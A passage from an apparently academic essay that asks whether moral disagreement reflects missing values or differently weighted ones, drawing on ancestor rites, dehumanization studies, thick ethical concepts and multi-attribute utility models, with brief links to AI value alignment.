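Many secular people in the West also take the wishes of the dead seriously. Their duty differs from the Confucian one in more than weight, even if the two often lead to the same action. Suppose Ana's father asked her to scatter his ashes at sea, and she does so after his death, though it takes a long journey and nobody would know if she hadn't. Her reason depends on what he asked for. Her great-great-grandfather asked her for nothing, so she has no reason of this kind to sweep his grave, however much weight she gives to the wishes of the dead. And if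 her father had asked for no ceremony, respect for his wishes would count against holding one, while a duty to perform the rites might still require it.

The story of the neglected grave shows how easily weighing a value differently can be confused with missing it altogether. In Recife, 87 percent of the poorer adults said the son's neglect would be wrong everywhere, compared with 20 percent of the Philadelphia students. But the most common reason people gave was that he had broken his promise. Haidt and colleagues couldn't tell whether this reason came from a belief in keeping agreements, a sense of family duty, or a rule learned in childhood. They could have separated the promise from the duty with a version in which the mother dies suddenly and the son never promises anything.

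Many secular people may really lack a concern for continuing the family line. If people want heirs only because they believe the dead need offerings, the duty depends on that belief. But some may want the line to continue even if the dead need nothing and no living person would be worse off if it ended. They would value the line's continuation for its own sake, and Ana may not value it at all.

### Missing, weak, or joined to different beliefs

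When a group seems to lack a concern that another group has, it may in fact lack it, or it may hold the concern but give it little weight. The two groups may also share a more general concern, such as avoiding harm to others, but apply it differently because they believe different things about the world. Turiel's account of the widow's fish is the clearest example of this third possibility.

Two tests could distinguish between these readings. One is to offer secular people a choice in which honouring an ancestor requires no sacrifice. Suppose a stranger offers to tend the grave of Ana's great-great-grandfather, and no living person will ever find out. If Ana gave any weight to honouring ancestors, she would prefer that he tend it. The other test is to find people who have stopped believing in spirits and ask whether they would still mind if the rites ended.

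| If secular people… | When the rites are free and secret, they… | After losing the belief in spirits, former believers… |
|---|---|---|
| lack the concern | don't care either way | still mind if the rites end |
| give it a low weight | prefer that someone performs them | still mind if the rites end |
| share a concern about harm but hold different beliefs | don't care either way | no longer mind |

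Neither test is as clear-cut in practice. Ana might accept the offer because refusing seems rude, and a former believer might keep burning incense out of habit or for his mother's sake. Interviewers would have to ask the former believer to imagine that the rites had lapsed and that no living relative had noticed or cared.

To apply a version of the second test to purity, researchers could ask people in Bhubaneswar to suppose that a son's meal could not affect his father's soul, and then ask whether he may eat the chicken. The Brazilian interviews come closest to this so far. Many of the poorer adults still condemned acts in which they saw no victim, so different beliefs about harm probably don't explain the whole gap between them and the students.

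The high rate of incense burning in Vietnam doesn't show whether duties to ancestors depend on belief in spirits, because people who claim no religion may still believe in them. Across the five places Pew surveyed, at least four in ten adults without a religion believe in a god or unseen beings. Christians take part in ancestor rites less than other groups, but they are also a poor test because most believe in souls and some churches discourage the rites. It would be most informative to interview people who burned incense last year and say that no spirits exist.

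## Experiments and historical records on people denied moral concern

Disputes over a widow's meal or an ancestor's grave are mild compared with slavery and genocide. A slaveholder could care for his own sick child and sell an enslaved woman's child in the same week. He seems to have given the second child's suffering no weight at all, rather than slightly less weight than his own child's.

A common explanation for atrocities is dehumanization, or regarding some people as less than fully human. If this is right, perpetrators may share most of their neighbours' moral concerns but not apply them to their victims. Critics argue that many of them know their victims are human.

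### Caring less and caring about fewer people

A person can neglect someone's suffering because he cares little about suffering in general, or because he cares about it a great deal but only in certain people. Suppose two officials, Hana and Ivan, decide who gets painkillers in a country with slavery. Each of them values a treatment plan as follows:

$$V = w \sum_i s_i\, r_i$$

Here $r_i$ is the number of days of pain the plan spares person $i$, and $w$ is the official's weight on suffering. The scope term $s_i$ is 1 if the official counts person $i$ and 0 if not. The table shows how many coins each official, and a machine that lacks the concern, would spend to spare someone a day of pain.

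| | Weight on suffering | Pays for a citizen | Pays for a slave | Pays for a slave once persuaded to count slaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hana | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ivan | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Machine | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a day's treatment costs 5 coins, Hana treats nobody, and Ivan treats every citizen but no slaves. A slave in pain then gets no treatment from Hana, Ivan or the machine. If the price falls to half a coin, Hana treats everyone, but Ivan still leaves out the slaves. Cheaper medicine can therefore make up for giving people's pain little weight, but not for excluding some people from moral concern entirely.

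Like Ben with the prisoners' friendships, Ivan still has the dimension of suffering but sets its scope to zero for some people. If someone persuades him to count slaves, his full weight of 10 immediately applies to them, as the last column shows. Scope can also be partial. An official with $s_i = 0.2$ would count a slave's pain at a fifth of a citizen's.

### How far people extend their concern

The philosopher Peter Singer popularized the image of a moral circle, a boundary around the beings whose interests a person thinks worth considering. Crimston, Bain and colleagues (2016) turned it into a questionnaire in *Moral expansiveness*. Respondents place each of 30 entities in one of four zones. An entity scores 3 in the inner circle (highest concern), 2 in the outer circle, 1 on the fringes and 0 outside the boundary (no concern), so totals can range from 0 to 90.

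In the first study, 117 Americans had an average total score of 44.21, and their scores spanned 67 points. They showed the most moral concern for family and friends, followed by their own group, revered people, stigmatized people and outsiders. Intelligent animals came next, ahead of the environment, simpler animals and plants, and villains came last. Age, sex, religiosity and political conservatism had no significant relationship with the total score.

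Respondents barely varied in where they put family and friends, which fits the idea that people share a concern for others but disagree about its scope. But the total score combines scope with weight, which Crimston and colleagues call breadth and depth. Someone who puts 15 entities in the inner circle and 15 outside the boundary scores 45, the same as someone who puts 15 in the outer circle and 15 on the fringes and excludes nobody. To find people like Ivan, researchers would have to count how many entities each respondent puts outside the boundary.

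Respondents presumably thought that villains had forfeited their claim to concern by what they did. A person who withholds concern as a punishment is applying a moral rule, and he may think that anyone who did the same thing, including himself, would lose the same claim. That rule gives no reason to deny concern to a slave's child, who had done nothing to forfeit it.

### Rating groups as less evolved

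*The Ascent of Man* (Kteily, Bruneau and colleagues, 2015) measured open dehumanization with the drawing of human evolution in which five silhouettes progress from an ape-like ancestor on all fours to an upright modern human. Respondents moved a slider under the drawing, from 0 to 100, to show how evolved they considered the average member of each group. The 172 Americans in the analysis rated Europeans and Japanese people about the same as Americans, but rated Arabs 10.6 points lower on average and Muslims 14.0 points lower.

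The same respondents answered a standard questionnaire on empathy, with items such as "I often have tender, concerned feelings for people less fortunate than me." None of its four scales was related to dehumanization, but agreement that superior groups should dominate inferior ones was strongly related to it. If people dehumanized others mostly because they cared little about anybody, those who dehumanized more should have reported less empathy. The result fits Ivan better than Hana, though a sample of 172 could be too small to detect a weak relationship. The result also depends on whom respondents had in mind, since Ivan could sincerely agree that he feels tenderly towards the less fortunate while thinking only of poor citizens.

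In a second study, 130 Americans gave such ratings of Arabs. Those who dehumanized Arabs more gave them a smaller share of immigration visas and reacted less strongly to a story in which police arrest an Arab teenager for shoplifting but send his White accomplice home. Both results held after the researchers allowed for how coldly respondents felt towards Arabs. People who dehumanized Arabs more also donated less of a 50-cent bonus to civilian victims of drone strikes, as opposed to victims of the Boston Marathon bombing.

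These findings show people discounting a group, which is less extreme than excluding it. A separate sample, which saw the drawing without instructions, still rated Muslims at about 78 out of 100 on average, compared with 91 for Americans. But these averages can include a minority who answered near zero, and the people who carry out atrocities may come from such a minority.

### A weaker response in the brain

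People may be reluctant to admit that they see others as less than human, so some researchers have looked for signs of it in brain scans. In *Dehumanizing the Lowest of the Low*, Harris and Fiske (2006) scanned ten Princeton students as they looked at 48 photographs of people from eight social groups. They focused on the medial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that is reliably more active when people think about a person than about an object.

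The region responded significantly to pictures of middle-class Americans, Olympic athletes, rich people, business professionals, elderly people and disabled people. It did not respond significantly to pictures of homeless people or drug addicts, which mostly disgusted the students. Harris and Fiske concluded that people may perceive such groups as less than human. They found the reduced response again in *Social groups that elicit disgust are differentially processed in mPFC*.

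The response to the disgust groups in the 2006 study was only weaker, though the result is often taken to mean that it was absent. In the area where responses to the other three kinds of group overlapped, effect sizes for those groups ranged from 0.41 to 0.50, and the effect size for the disgust groups was 0.30. With ten participants, an effect of that size can easily fall short of statistical significance. Harris and Fiske also caution that thinking about people may not be the region's only function. The students only named the emotion they felt, so the scans can't show whether they would have let a homeless person go without a painkiller.

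Some evidence suggests that dehumanization and strong dislike are separate attitudes. Bruneau, Jacoby and colleagues (2018) had people in a scanner judge ten groups, including Europeans, Muslims and rats, on several scales. The participants' brain responses differed between judging how human a group was and judging how much they disliked it. The study doesn't show which attitude leads to violence.

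### Harm for gain and harm as punishment

Suppose a robber shoots a stranger for his wallet, and a man whose wife has been murdered shoots the killer. The robber has no wish for the stranger to suffer, but the widower may want the killer to suffer and to know why. Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2017) argue in *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence* that dehumanization helps explain only violence like the robber's. They define dehumanization narrowly, as failing to recognize another person's mind, including the ability to plan, feel pain, love and hate.

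In the first experiment, with 187 people, those who saw less of a mind in sweatshop workers and laboratory animals were more willing to approve of sweatshops and animal experiments (a correlation of −0.39). How much of a mind they saw in murderers and enemy soldiers was unrelated to their approval of execution and killing in war (−0.01). The second experiment asked 101 people about drone strikes. The correlation between perceived mind and approval was −0.34 for civilians killed by accident and 0.11 for terrorists.

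A third experiment manipulated dehumanization directly. The researchers asked 363 people to imagine that they could anonymously break a stranger's thumb. Some were told they would get $2 million for it, and others that the stranger recruited poor young women into prostitution. Half of each group read only that the stranger was a man. The rest read that he was a 29-year-old called John who was ambitious and imaginative but high-strung and insecure.

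| Average willingness to break his thumb | "A man" | "John" |
|---|---|---|
| For $2 million | 4.64 | 3.90 |
| For recruiting women into prostitution | 4.04 | 4.13 |

The description made people less willing to hurt him for money but made no difference when they were punishing him. The claim that the two motives work differently depends on the difference between those two effects, which was not statistically significant at the usual threshold ($p = 0.086$). However, FORRT, which keeps a public record of replication attempts, lists Holzmeister and colleagues' 2024 replication of the research as successful.

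In the formula, the robber gives the stranger an $s_i$ of 0, so any gain outweighs the harm. The widower gives the killer a negative $s_i$, so the killer's pain makes the outcome better. He still takes suffering into account, but he reverses its sign for one man. A machine with no concern for suffering would have no such reason to torture anybody.

### Whether perpetrators recognize their victims as human

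The philosopher Kate Manne argued in 2016 that cruelty often depends on recognizing the victim as human. A person who calls someone a rat to humiliate him must assume that he understands the insult, which a rat would not. Rai and colleagues make a similar point about show trials, because trying to convince victims that they are guilty only makes sense if they can understand guilt.

In 2021 the psychologist Harriet Over set out seven challenges to the dehumanization hypothesis. According to *The Uniquely Powerful Impact of Explicit, Blatant Dehumanization* (Landry, Ghezae and colleagues, 2025), one of her objections is that perpetrators call their victims animals but also describe them in terms that fit only people, such as criminals and traitors. Animal names may therefore be a vivid way of expressing hatred for people whom the speaker sees as fully human.

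Landry and colleagues tested that reading by pooling 88 papers and datasets with 128,022 participants. Support for violence had a correlation of 0.35 with dehumanization and 0.16 with dislike. In a model that included both, dehumanization still predicted support for violence (coefficient 0.30), but dislike added almost nothing (0.04). The comparison was somewhat biased against dislike, because 63 percent of the measures recorded only general coldness. Measures of prejudiced attitudes had a correlation of 0.33 with support for violence, nearly as high as dehumanization's.

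The researchers therefore ran new surveys with stronger measures of dislike, covering 3,773 people in the United States, Russia, Ukraine, Israel, the Palestinian diaspora and India. Dehumanization again predicted support for violence independently of dislike, and many respondents said they meant their ratings literally. These studies measured what people would support, which may differ from what they would do.

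The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. For Landry and colleagues, a person dehumanizes a group if he openly ranks it below humanity, even if he thinks its members plan and scheme. On their account, devout Nazis recognized Jews as members of the human species but believed they lacked the moral qualities of true human beings. Rai and colleagues would not call that dehumanization. In *Reply to Fincher et al.* (2018), they note that their critics accept both that failing to see a victim's mind makes people indifferent enough to harm him for gain, and that harming someone for moral reasons may require seeing his mind.

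Nazi propaganda offers evidence for both sides. In 2022 Landry, Orr and Mere studied words for mental states in Nazi propaganda about Jews from 1927 to 1945. In the years before the Holocaust, propagandists increasingly denied Jews the capacity for basic human experiences, which fits the theory that dehumanization weakens concern before mass killing. But once the Holocaust began, they credited Jews with more capacity to plan and intend, which fits the picture of a hated and calculating enemy. Propaganda shows what its writers wanted people to believe, so we can't infer what the killers thought from either trend.

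A propagandist who convinces readers that a group feels little pain changes $r_i$, the amount of suffering they think is at stake. Those readers are mistaken about a fact, like a surgeon who operates on infants without anaesthetic because he thinks they can't feel pain. Convincing readers that the group's pain doesn't matter changes $s_i$ instead. Evidence about pain could correct the first error but might not correct the second.

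Some American slaveholders made the second error. In an 1852 speech, Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, pointed out that Virginia's laws punished enslaved people for dozens of crimes and that Southern laws forbade teaching them to read. Because nobody passes such laws about farm animals, he concluded that slaveholders already conceded that slaves were intelligent and responsible human beings, and that he didn't need to prove it to them.

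The United States Constitution counted a slave as three fifths of a person when settling how many seats each state would have in Congress. The slave states wanted slaves to count in full because that would have given them more seats. The fraction therefore doesn't measure how much anyone cared about slaves, though Harris and Fiske take the clause to imply that people saw slaves as less than human.

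### How harmful an exclusion is while it lasts

Ivan's slaves get no painkillers, so being excluded from his concern is as bad for them as if he lacked that concern altogether. People who are hated as well as excluded may be worse off than they would be under an indifferent machine.

Ivan denies moral concern to slaves, whereas the machine's missing value leaves everyone unprotected. Ivan also lives among people who care about more groups than he does and may hide a runaway or vote against him. If every official were a copy of the machine, a slave would have nobody to appeal to. Other people can protect victims only if they have some power, and in the worst genocides they had too little to save most of the victims.

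### Whether an exclusion is easier to reverse

In 1787 British abolitionists used a medallion showing a chained man who asks, "Am I not a man and a brother?" They were appealing to the concern readers already had for their brothers, and asking them to extend it to the man in chains.

John Newton's life shows that a person can come to extend moral concern to people he once denied it. Newton captained slave ships in the early 1750s, when he was already a devout Christian and wrote affectionate letters home to his wife. In 1788 he published a pamphlet condemning the slave trade, and he later gave evidence against it. His letters make it hard to believe that he acquired a concern for suffering only in old age. But more than thirty years passed between his last voyage and the pamphlet, so a concern that someone already has for some people may be slow to extend to others.

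Experiments show faster changes on a much smaller scale. In the thumb experiment, the few details about John made people less willing to hurt him for money. Harris and Fiske also describe an earlier brain-imaging study in which White participants looked at Black faces. Regions associated with vigilance and arousal responded when the task encouraged participants to categorize the faces, but not when it encouraged them to see each face as an individual. Neither study tested whether the effect lasted, and neither involved people who had already harmed anyone.

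The scope of a person's moral concern can also shrink. Kteily and colleagues found that open dehumanization rose immediately after the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013 and the murder of a British soldier, Lee Rigby, in London the same year. In quieter times, differences between people were fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.60 between ratings given four months apart. A person's scope of concern may therefore change quickly in response to fear but rather slowly otherwise.

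Societies' moral circles seem to have widened over the past few centuries. Crimston and colleagues mention that Spain took steps in 2008 to give great apes basic rights, and that New Zealand recognized the Whanganui River as a legal person in 2012. But laws can change even if the people who excluded others never change their minds, because different people come to power or a new generation grows up with a wider circle. The United States abolished slavery in 1865, after a civil war that killed hundreds of thousands of people. The Holocaust ended because the Allied armies defeated Germany. Neither case shows that argument alone would have been enough.

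The evidence therefore supports a limited advantage for exclusions. A person who already has the concern can extend it for reasons he accepts, but he may be slow to do so. Engineers who still control a machine might retrain it in less time than it took Newton to write his pamphlet. The historical record also makes reversal look easier than it is, because people who wipe out a group can't later extend moral concern to its members. Newton wrote that his confession came too late to prevent or repair the misery he had helped to cause.

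## Philosophical objections to treating value as dimensions

The formulas for Ana's budget and Ivan's painkillers assume that an observer can measure how much of each concern an outcome contains before deciding how much that concern matters, and that each concern contributes independently of whatever else the outcome contains. Many philosophers reject one or both assumptions. If they are right, there may be no definite answer to whether two people weigh the same concern differently or one of them lacks it.

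### Thick concepts

Words such as *cruel*, *courageous* and *selfish* both evaluate an act and describe it, whereas *good* and *wrong* convey very little about what happened. An act can be bad in countless ways, but it is selfish only if the agent puts herself ahead of others to some degree. In 1985 the philosopher Bernard Williams called concepts like *selfish* thick and concepts like *bad* thin. He thought that the facts guide how people apply a thick concept, and that the concept also guides how they act. Someone who sees that a remark would be cruel, for example, often has a reason not to make it.

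A weighted sum separates describing an outcome, with the amount $x_i$, from evaluating it, with the weight $w_i$. To treat cruelty as a dimension, an observer would measure how cruel each act is and then multiply that amount by how much cruelty matters.

John McDowell argued in 1981 that nobody could measure something like cruelty separately from evaluating it. An outsider who can't see, even in imagination, what people have against cruelty might try to learn the word from examples. He learns that it's cruel for a boy to pull the wings off a fly, for a mother to refuse to speak to her small son for a week, and for a guest to read a shy man's love letters aloud at dinner, but that a dentist who causes more pain than any of them isn't cruel. If *cruel* were a neutral description with a negative attitude attached, the outsider could learn the description and apply the word correctly to new cases.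 McDowell thought he couldn't, and concluded that the description can't be separated from the attitude. As Croom explains in *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations*, McDowell drew on Wittgenstein's discussion of following a rule. Any finite list of examples fits many different rules, so the outsider can't work out from the list alone which rule to apply to new cases.

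In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, Pekka Väyrynen uses the term "shapelessness" for the stronger claim behind this argument, that cruel acts have no real similarity that someone could grasp in purely non-evaluative terms. Margaret Little observed in 2000 that people would struggle to say what the many ways of being cruel have in common without relying on their understanding of *cruel*. But this struggle is only weak evidence for shapelessness. People used the word *water* for thousands of years before anyone discovered that water is H₂O, and cruelty might also have a pattern that nobody has found yet.

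McDowell's argument also allows that someone could understand a concern and give it zero weight. His outsider fails because he can't grasp the point of the word. An atheist who grew up among believers may know exactly which jokes they would call blasphemous without condemning any of them. So cruelty could still be an axis, but only someone who understands what people find wrong with cruelty could place actions on it.

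Thick concepts are harder to reconcile with the idea that people share their concerns. Williams noted that they often have a point only within a particular way of life, as *chaste* does within a certain sexual morality, and that some societies might have no concept of courage. If he is right, a researcher can't assume that a Brahman in Bhubaneswar and a student in Philadelphia both care about purity, with weights of, say, 8 and 1. The student may have no concept that covers the same acts. People would then lack many concerns that others have, even though every society has some words for good and bad.

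### Pulling description and evaluation apart

The simplest reply to McDowell is that a thick concept is a neutral description plus a thin evaluation. On this view, calling an act *rude* means that it causes offence by showing a lack of respect, and is bad for that reason. His argument works well against this version, because it implies that an outsider could learn the description and ignore the evaluation.

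Other philosophers separate the two parts in a way that leaves the outsider unable to predict how people will use the word. In 1992 Stephan Burton proposed that *selfish* means roughly "bad in a certain way because of some particular instance of putting oneself first." Keeping a benefit that could have gone to two other people may not be selfish, but keeping one that could have gone to seven may be. So the outsider can recognize people who put themselves first, but he can't tell which of them are selfish.

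Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka gave a more detailed analysis in 2009, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes. On their account, a courageous act is good because the agent accepts harm, or the risk of it, for goods that outweigh it. The analysis uses only thin evaluations and neutral descriptions, but an outsider still can't apply it without knowing which goods are worth the risk. McDowell's premise about the outsider can therefore be true even if description and evaluation are separate components.

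This preserves the separation but doesn't make the axis independent. Suppose two soldiers run across the same field under fire, one to fetch a wounded friend and the other to fetch his hat. They take equal risks, but only the first acts courageously, because a friend's life is worth the risk and a hat isn't. Nobody can measure courage here without first weighing friendship against safety. If Ben gives friendship more weight than Ana does, he may see courage in acts that she considers merely reckless. Their different weights for friendship then change how much courage each of them sees.

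*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) uses thick concepts to criticize the practice of treating preferences as the basic description of human values. A person who wants to be helpful and honest has to apply the concepts of helpfulness and honesty, and most such concepts are thick, as are beauty, humor and health. A utility score records only that one option is preferable to another. The paper argues that researchers should model how people construct their preferences from values and reasons. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Lowe et al., 2025) also proposes using thick models of value, to align institutions as well as AI systems.

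Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that a utility function assumes people can always trade one value against another. Suppose Ana can't decide between a clinic and a garden. If she valued them exactly equally, adding a bench to the garden would make her choose the garden. If she still can't decide with the bench added, no single pair of weights describes her. A range of weights might, such as one where a garden is worth between 0.8 and 1.2 clinics. But if Ben's range is 0.9 to 1.3, it is unclear whether he weighs gardens differently from Ana.

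### Pleasure in another person's pain

Even if an observer could measure every concern, the overall value might not be their sum. Suppose a stranger falls in the street and a spectator is delighted to see him in pain. The spectator did nothing to cause the fall and can't help. The table gives one plausible set of values for this case and three variations on it.

| | Nobody is hurt | The stranger is in pain |
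|---|---|---|
| Spectator feels nothing | 0 | −10 |
| Spectator is delighted | 2 | −13 |

If pleasure always added 2 and the victim's pain always subtracted 10, a spectator's delight in an accident would improve it from −10 to −8. A strict hedonist, who thinks only the amounts of pleasure and pain matter, accepts this result. Most people would say the spectator's delight makes things worse.

In *The additive fallacy* (Kagan, 1988), the philosopher Shelly Kagan criticized a common form of argument that ignores this possibility. A writer describes two cases that differ in one factor, asks whether the difference matters, and applies the answer everywhere. James Rachels, for example, imagined a man who drowns his young cousin and another who finds his cousin already drowning and lets him die. Both seem equally bad, so Rachels concluded that the difference between killing and letting die doesn't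 matter in euthanasia either. This inference works only if a factor makes the same difference in every setting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Kagan replied that one could just as well choose two cases in which killing seems far worse. He also asked why moral factors should be added together rather than multiplied or combined in some other way. In the table, someone who tested pleasure only where nobody was hurt would give it a value of 2 and get the accident wrong by 5 points.

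G. E. Moore warned against adding values in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903). He held that a whole can be worth much more or less than the sum of its parts, and called such wholes organic. His example was the awareness of a beautiful object. He thought this awareness was worth a great deal, even though the object is worth little or nothing if nobody sees it and awareness of something dull may also be worth little. Heathwood (2013), in *Organic Unities*, asks whether a life is worth the sum of its days. If it were, a life that went from misery to joy would be no better than one with the same days in reverse order.

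Moore insisted that a part keeps the same value in every whole, so he could say that the spectator's pleasure is still worth 2, the pain is worth −10, and the combination of the two is worth a further −5. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy holds that a feature can count in favour of an act in one case and against it in another. On his view, the pleasure itself counts against the scene and is worth −3. Both accounts reach −13, but they differ on where a hedonist who says −8 goes wrong. On Moore's account, he values pleasure and pain correctly but omits a concern about how they combine. On Dancy's, he has the right concerns but gives pleasure a positive weight when in this setting it should be negative. The hedonist's choices would be the same under either description.

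Some philosophers think that Moore's principle is mistaken. *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities* casts doubt on it. In *Is value additive?*, Schwarz defends the view that a thing's goodness is always the sum of the goodness of its features, starting from what an agent desires for its own sake. A defender of this view could say that people value only pleasure that isn't at someone else's expense, not pleasure as such. The sum then comes out right, but only because the list of things people value has changed.

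### When a sum can fit a person's choices

Adding up separate scores for different goods requires what Morton calls preferential independence, also known as separability, which means that preferences about some goods don't depend on the levels of the others. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out the theory in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), a standard work on multi-attribute utility, the mathematics of choosing between options with several good features. When at least three goods matter and a few technical conditions hold, a sum of separate scores can reproduce a person's ranking if and only if every group of goods meets this condition.

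Suppose Ana enjoys gardens only with friends, and values a town as follows, where $c$ is the number of clinics, $g$ the number of gardens and $f$ the level of friendship:

$$V = c + g f$$

| | Value when f = 0 | Value when f = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 clinics, 1 garden | 2 | 4 |
| 1 clinic, 3 gardens | 1 | 7 |

Ana prefers the town with two clinics when neither town offers friendship, and the town with three gardens when both do. No sum of separate scores for clinics, gardens and friendship can reproduce both choices. Friendship is the same for both towns in each comparison, so its score cancels out, and the remaining scores must favour the same town both times. A researcher who checked one good at a time would miss the problem, because an extra clinic, garden or unit of friendship never makes Ana's town worse. The same check would reveal the problem in the spectator's case, because delight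 is better than indifference when nobody is hurt but worse when somebody is.

A person who thinks that the value of the future is a product of several goods needn't reject separability, provided that no factor reaches zero. When every factor is positive, the sum of their logarithms ranks outcomes in the same order as the product. If $V = c \times g \times f$, for example, the two towns in the table are worth $2f$ and $3f$, and the second is better at every positive level of friendship. At $f = 0$ both towns are worth nothing, so neither is better.

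The agreement covers only guaranteed outcomes. A coin toss between outcomes worth 1 and 9 has an average value of 5, which is better than a guaranteed 4. If the agent averages natural logarithms instead, the toss scores about 1.10 and the guaranteed outcome about 1.39, so the guaranteed outcome ranks higher. Keeney and Raiffa therefore treat ranking guaranteed outcomes and ranking gambles as separate problems with separate conditions.

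### What it costs to repair the sum

One repair is to add interaction terms. If $p$ is 1 when the spectator is delighted and $h$ is 1 when the stranger is hurt, the four values in the spectator table follow from

$$V = 2p - 10h - 5ph$$

The formula is accurate but no longer gives pleasure a single weight, because the amount delight adds, $2 - 5h$, depends on $h$. Two people can now agree on every concern and every separate weight and still differ over the last term. An official who lacked that term would see nothing wrong with selling tickets to accidents he couldn't prevent. The number of possible terms also grows quickly, since ten concerns have 45 pairs and 1,013 combinations of two or more. If every combination had its own adjustable weight, the model could fit almost any pattern of choices, so a good fit would be poor evidence that the ten concerns were the right ones.

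A second repair is to redefine the dimensions. *The Significance of Value Additivity* (Brown 2020) discusses an example that Graham Oddie based on Kant, in which happiness is good for a virtuous person but bad for a vicious one. Oddie replaces happiness with just deserts, which a person receives if she is virtuous and happy or vicious and unhappy. The table uses Brown's numbers for Kant and adds Nora, who thinks happiness is equally good for everyone.

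| | Kant's value | Virtue + just deserts | Nora's value | Virtue + happiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtuous and happy | 6 | 4 + 2 | 6 | 4 + 2 |
| Virtuous and unhappy | 4 | 4 + 0 | 4 | 4 + 0 |
| Vicious and unhappy | 2 | 0 + 2 | 0 | 0 + 0 |
| Vicious and happy | 0 | 0 + 0 | 2 | 0 + 2 |

With the new axis, Kant's values are a simple weighted sum, but Nora's are not, because she would have to count just deserts as good for virtuous people and bad for vicious ones. Each has a pair of axes on which their values add up, but no pair works for both. So redefining the dimensions to suit one person can make it impossible to describe someone else as weighing the same concerns differently.

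This repair cannot work for some values. Oddie gives the example of a view on which a person who is both virtuous and happy has value, while the other three combinations of virtue and happiness are equally worthless. Suppose the best case combines features $X$ and $Y$. Losing $Y$ alone makes it worse, so $Y$ must be worth more than its absence. But once $X$ is gone, losing $Y$ makes no difference, so $Y$ must be worth exactly as much as its absence. The same contradiction arises for any choice of two independent features. Goods follow this pattern too when the lack of any one of them removes the value of the rest.

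Brown shows that a sum can fit even this view if the features needn't be independent. For Kant's view, Brown would use four features, each of which rules out only one outcome. Not being both virtuous and happy gets −2, not being both virtuous and unhappy gets 0, not being both vicious and unhappy gets 2, and not being both vicious and happy gets 4. A virtuous, happy person has the last three features, totalling 6. The same method works for any values, and Brown concludes that additivity in this sense rules out nothing that matters. But nobody could work out the values of such features without already knowing the value of every outcome, so they would be useless for predicting what Kant would think of a new one.

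A more modest repair is to use the weighted sum only for small changes. Suppose Ana's town has one clinic, one garden and a friendship level of 2, so that $V = 3$. Near this point, the weights on clinics, gardens and friendship are 1, 2 and 1. If all three goods rise by 0.1, the weighted sum gives a value of 3.40, and the true value is 3.41. If instead gardens rise to 4 and friendship to 5, the weighted sum gives 12, and the true value is 21. The approximation is good enough for next year's budget but not for the unfamiliar outcomes that strong optimization can reach. It can also make a dormant concern look like a missing one, because Ana's local weight on gardens is zero in a town without friendship, even though she would value gardens if friendship rose.

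### Rotating the axes

Even when a weighted sum fits perfectly, the difference between reweighting and omission can depend on the choice of axes. Suppose Lena gives health and friendship equal weight, Omar gives health twice the weight of friendship, and the friendless machine counts only health. An observer can turn the axes by 45 degrees and describe each outcome by its total $t$ and its gap $d$ instead:

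$$t = \frac{\text{health} + \text{friendship}}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad d = \frac{\text{health} - \text{friendship}}{\sqrt 2}$$

| | Weight on health | Weight on friendship | Weight on total | Weight on gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lena | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Omar | 2 | 1 | 2.12 | 0.71 |
| Machine | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Each row describes the same choices on both sets of axes, so an outcome with 3 units of health and 1 of friendship is worth 7 to Omar on either. But on the original axes Lena and Omar share their concerns and the machine lacks one, while on the new axes Omar and the machine share their concerns and Lena lacks one. Rotating the axes has turned the machine's omission into a difference of weight, just as it turned one pair of factors into another in the table of survey answers.

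Some disagreements remain whichever axes the observer picks. If a policy cost a tenth of a unit of health and added a unit of friendship, it would score 0.9 for Lena, 0.8 for Omar and -0.1 for the machine. The machine would oppose a policy that both people want. A person who gave health twenty times the weight of friendship would oppose it too, so opposition doesn't show whether a value is missing or the weights are extreme.

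A natural response is that health and friendship are real concerns and the gap between them is an artefact. People give friendship as a reason for building a meeting hall, but hardly anyone would give "less surplus of health over friendship." Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' idea that evaluative concepts are the building blocks of reasons supports treating health and friendship as the dimensions. But the contrast between human and machine values then depends on which reasons people find intelligible, and if Williams is right, those differ between societies.

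A person's choices can also favour one set of axes. Suppose Ana ranks towns by the product of health, friendship and gardens, which gives the same ranking as the sum of their logarithms. In the table, the gap is health minus friendship.

| Gap | Fewer gardens | More gardens | Ana prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 × 5 × 1 = 25 | 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 | more gardens |
| 6 | 8 × 2 × 1 = 16 | 7 × 1 × 2 = 14 | fewer gardens |

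In both rows, Ana chooses between a combined 10 units of health and friendship with one garden and a combined 8 units with two. Her preference changes with the gap between health and friendship, so her values aren't separable on the rotated axes, although they are on the original ones. Straight-line sums can't provide this evidence, because they remain sums after any rotation. With diminishing returns, at least in this case, Ana's choices can show that health and friendship are better axes than their total and gap.

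The method works only if a person's values are separable along some set of axes, and different people may need different sets. Kant's values are separable along virtue and just deserts, and Nora's along virtue and happiness. Kant has no separate concern for happiness on his own axes, but on Nora's he gives it a weight that is positive or negative depending on a person's character.

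## Mathematical models of misweighted, omitted and invented concerns

When a person's values are separable, a formula can put a price on each kind of error. Ana's town is a convenient first case. Let her weights on health, beauty and friendship be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and let $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ be the units of budget spent on each:

$$V = 0.5\ln x_1 + 0.3\ln x_2 + 0.2\ln x_3, \qquad x_1+x_2+x_3 = 100$$

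The percentages below only illustrate the arithmetic. They are not estimates of the losses a real machine would cause, because nobody has measured human values this way.

### Diminishing returns

Ana's spending matches her weights because one more unit spent on a good adds about $w_i/x_i$ to her value. At her best budget this amount is the same for every good, because otherwise she could gain by moving a unit from one to another. An optimizer with weights $v_i$ that also add up to one spends $100v_i$ for the same reason. By Ana's standard, the loss from letting it choose is

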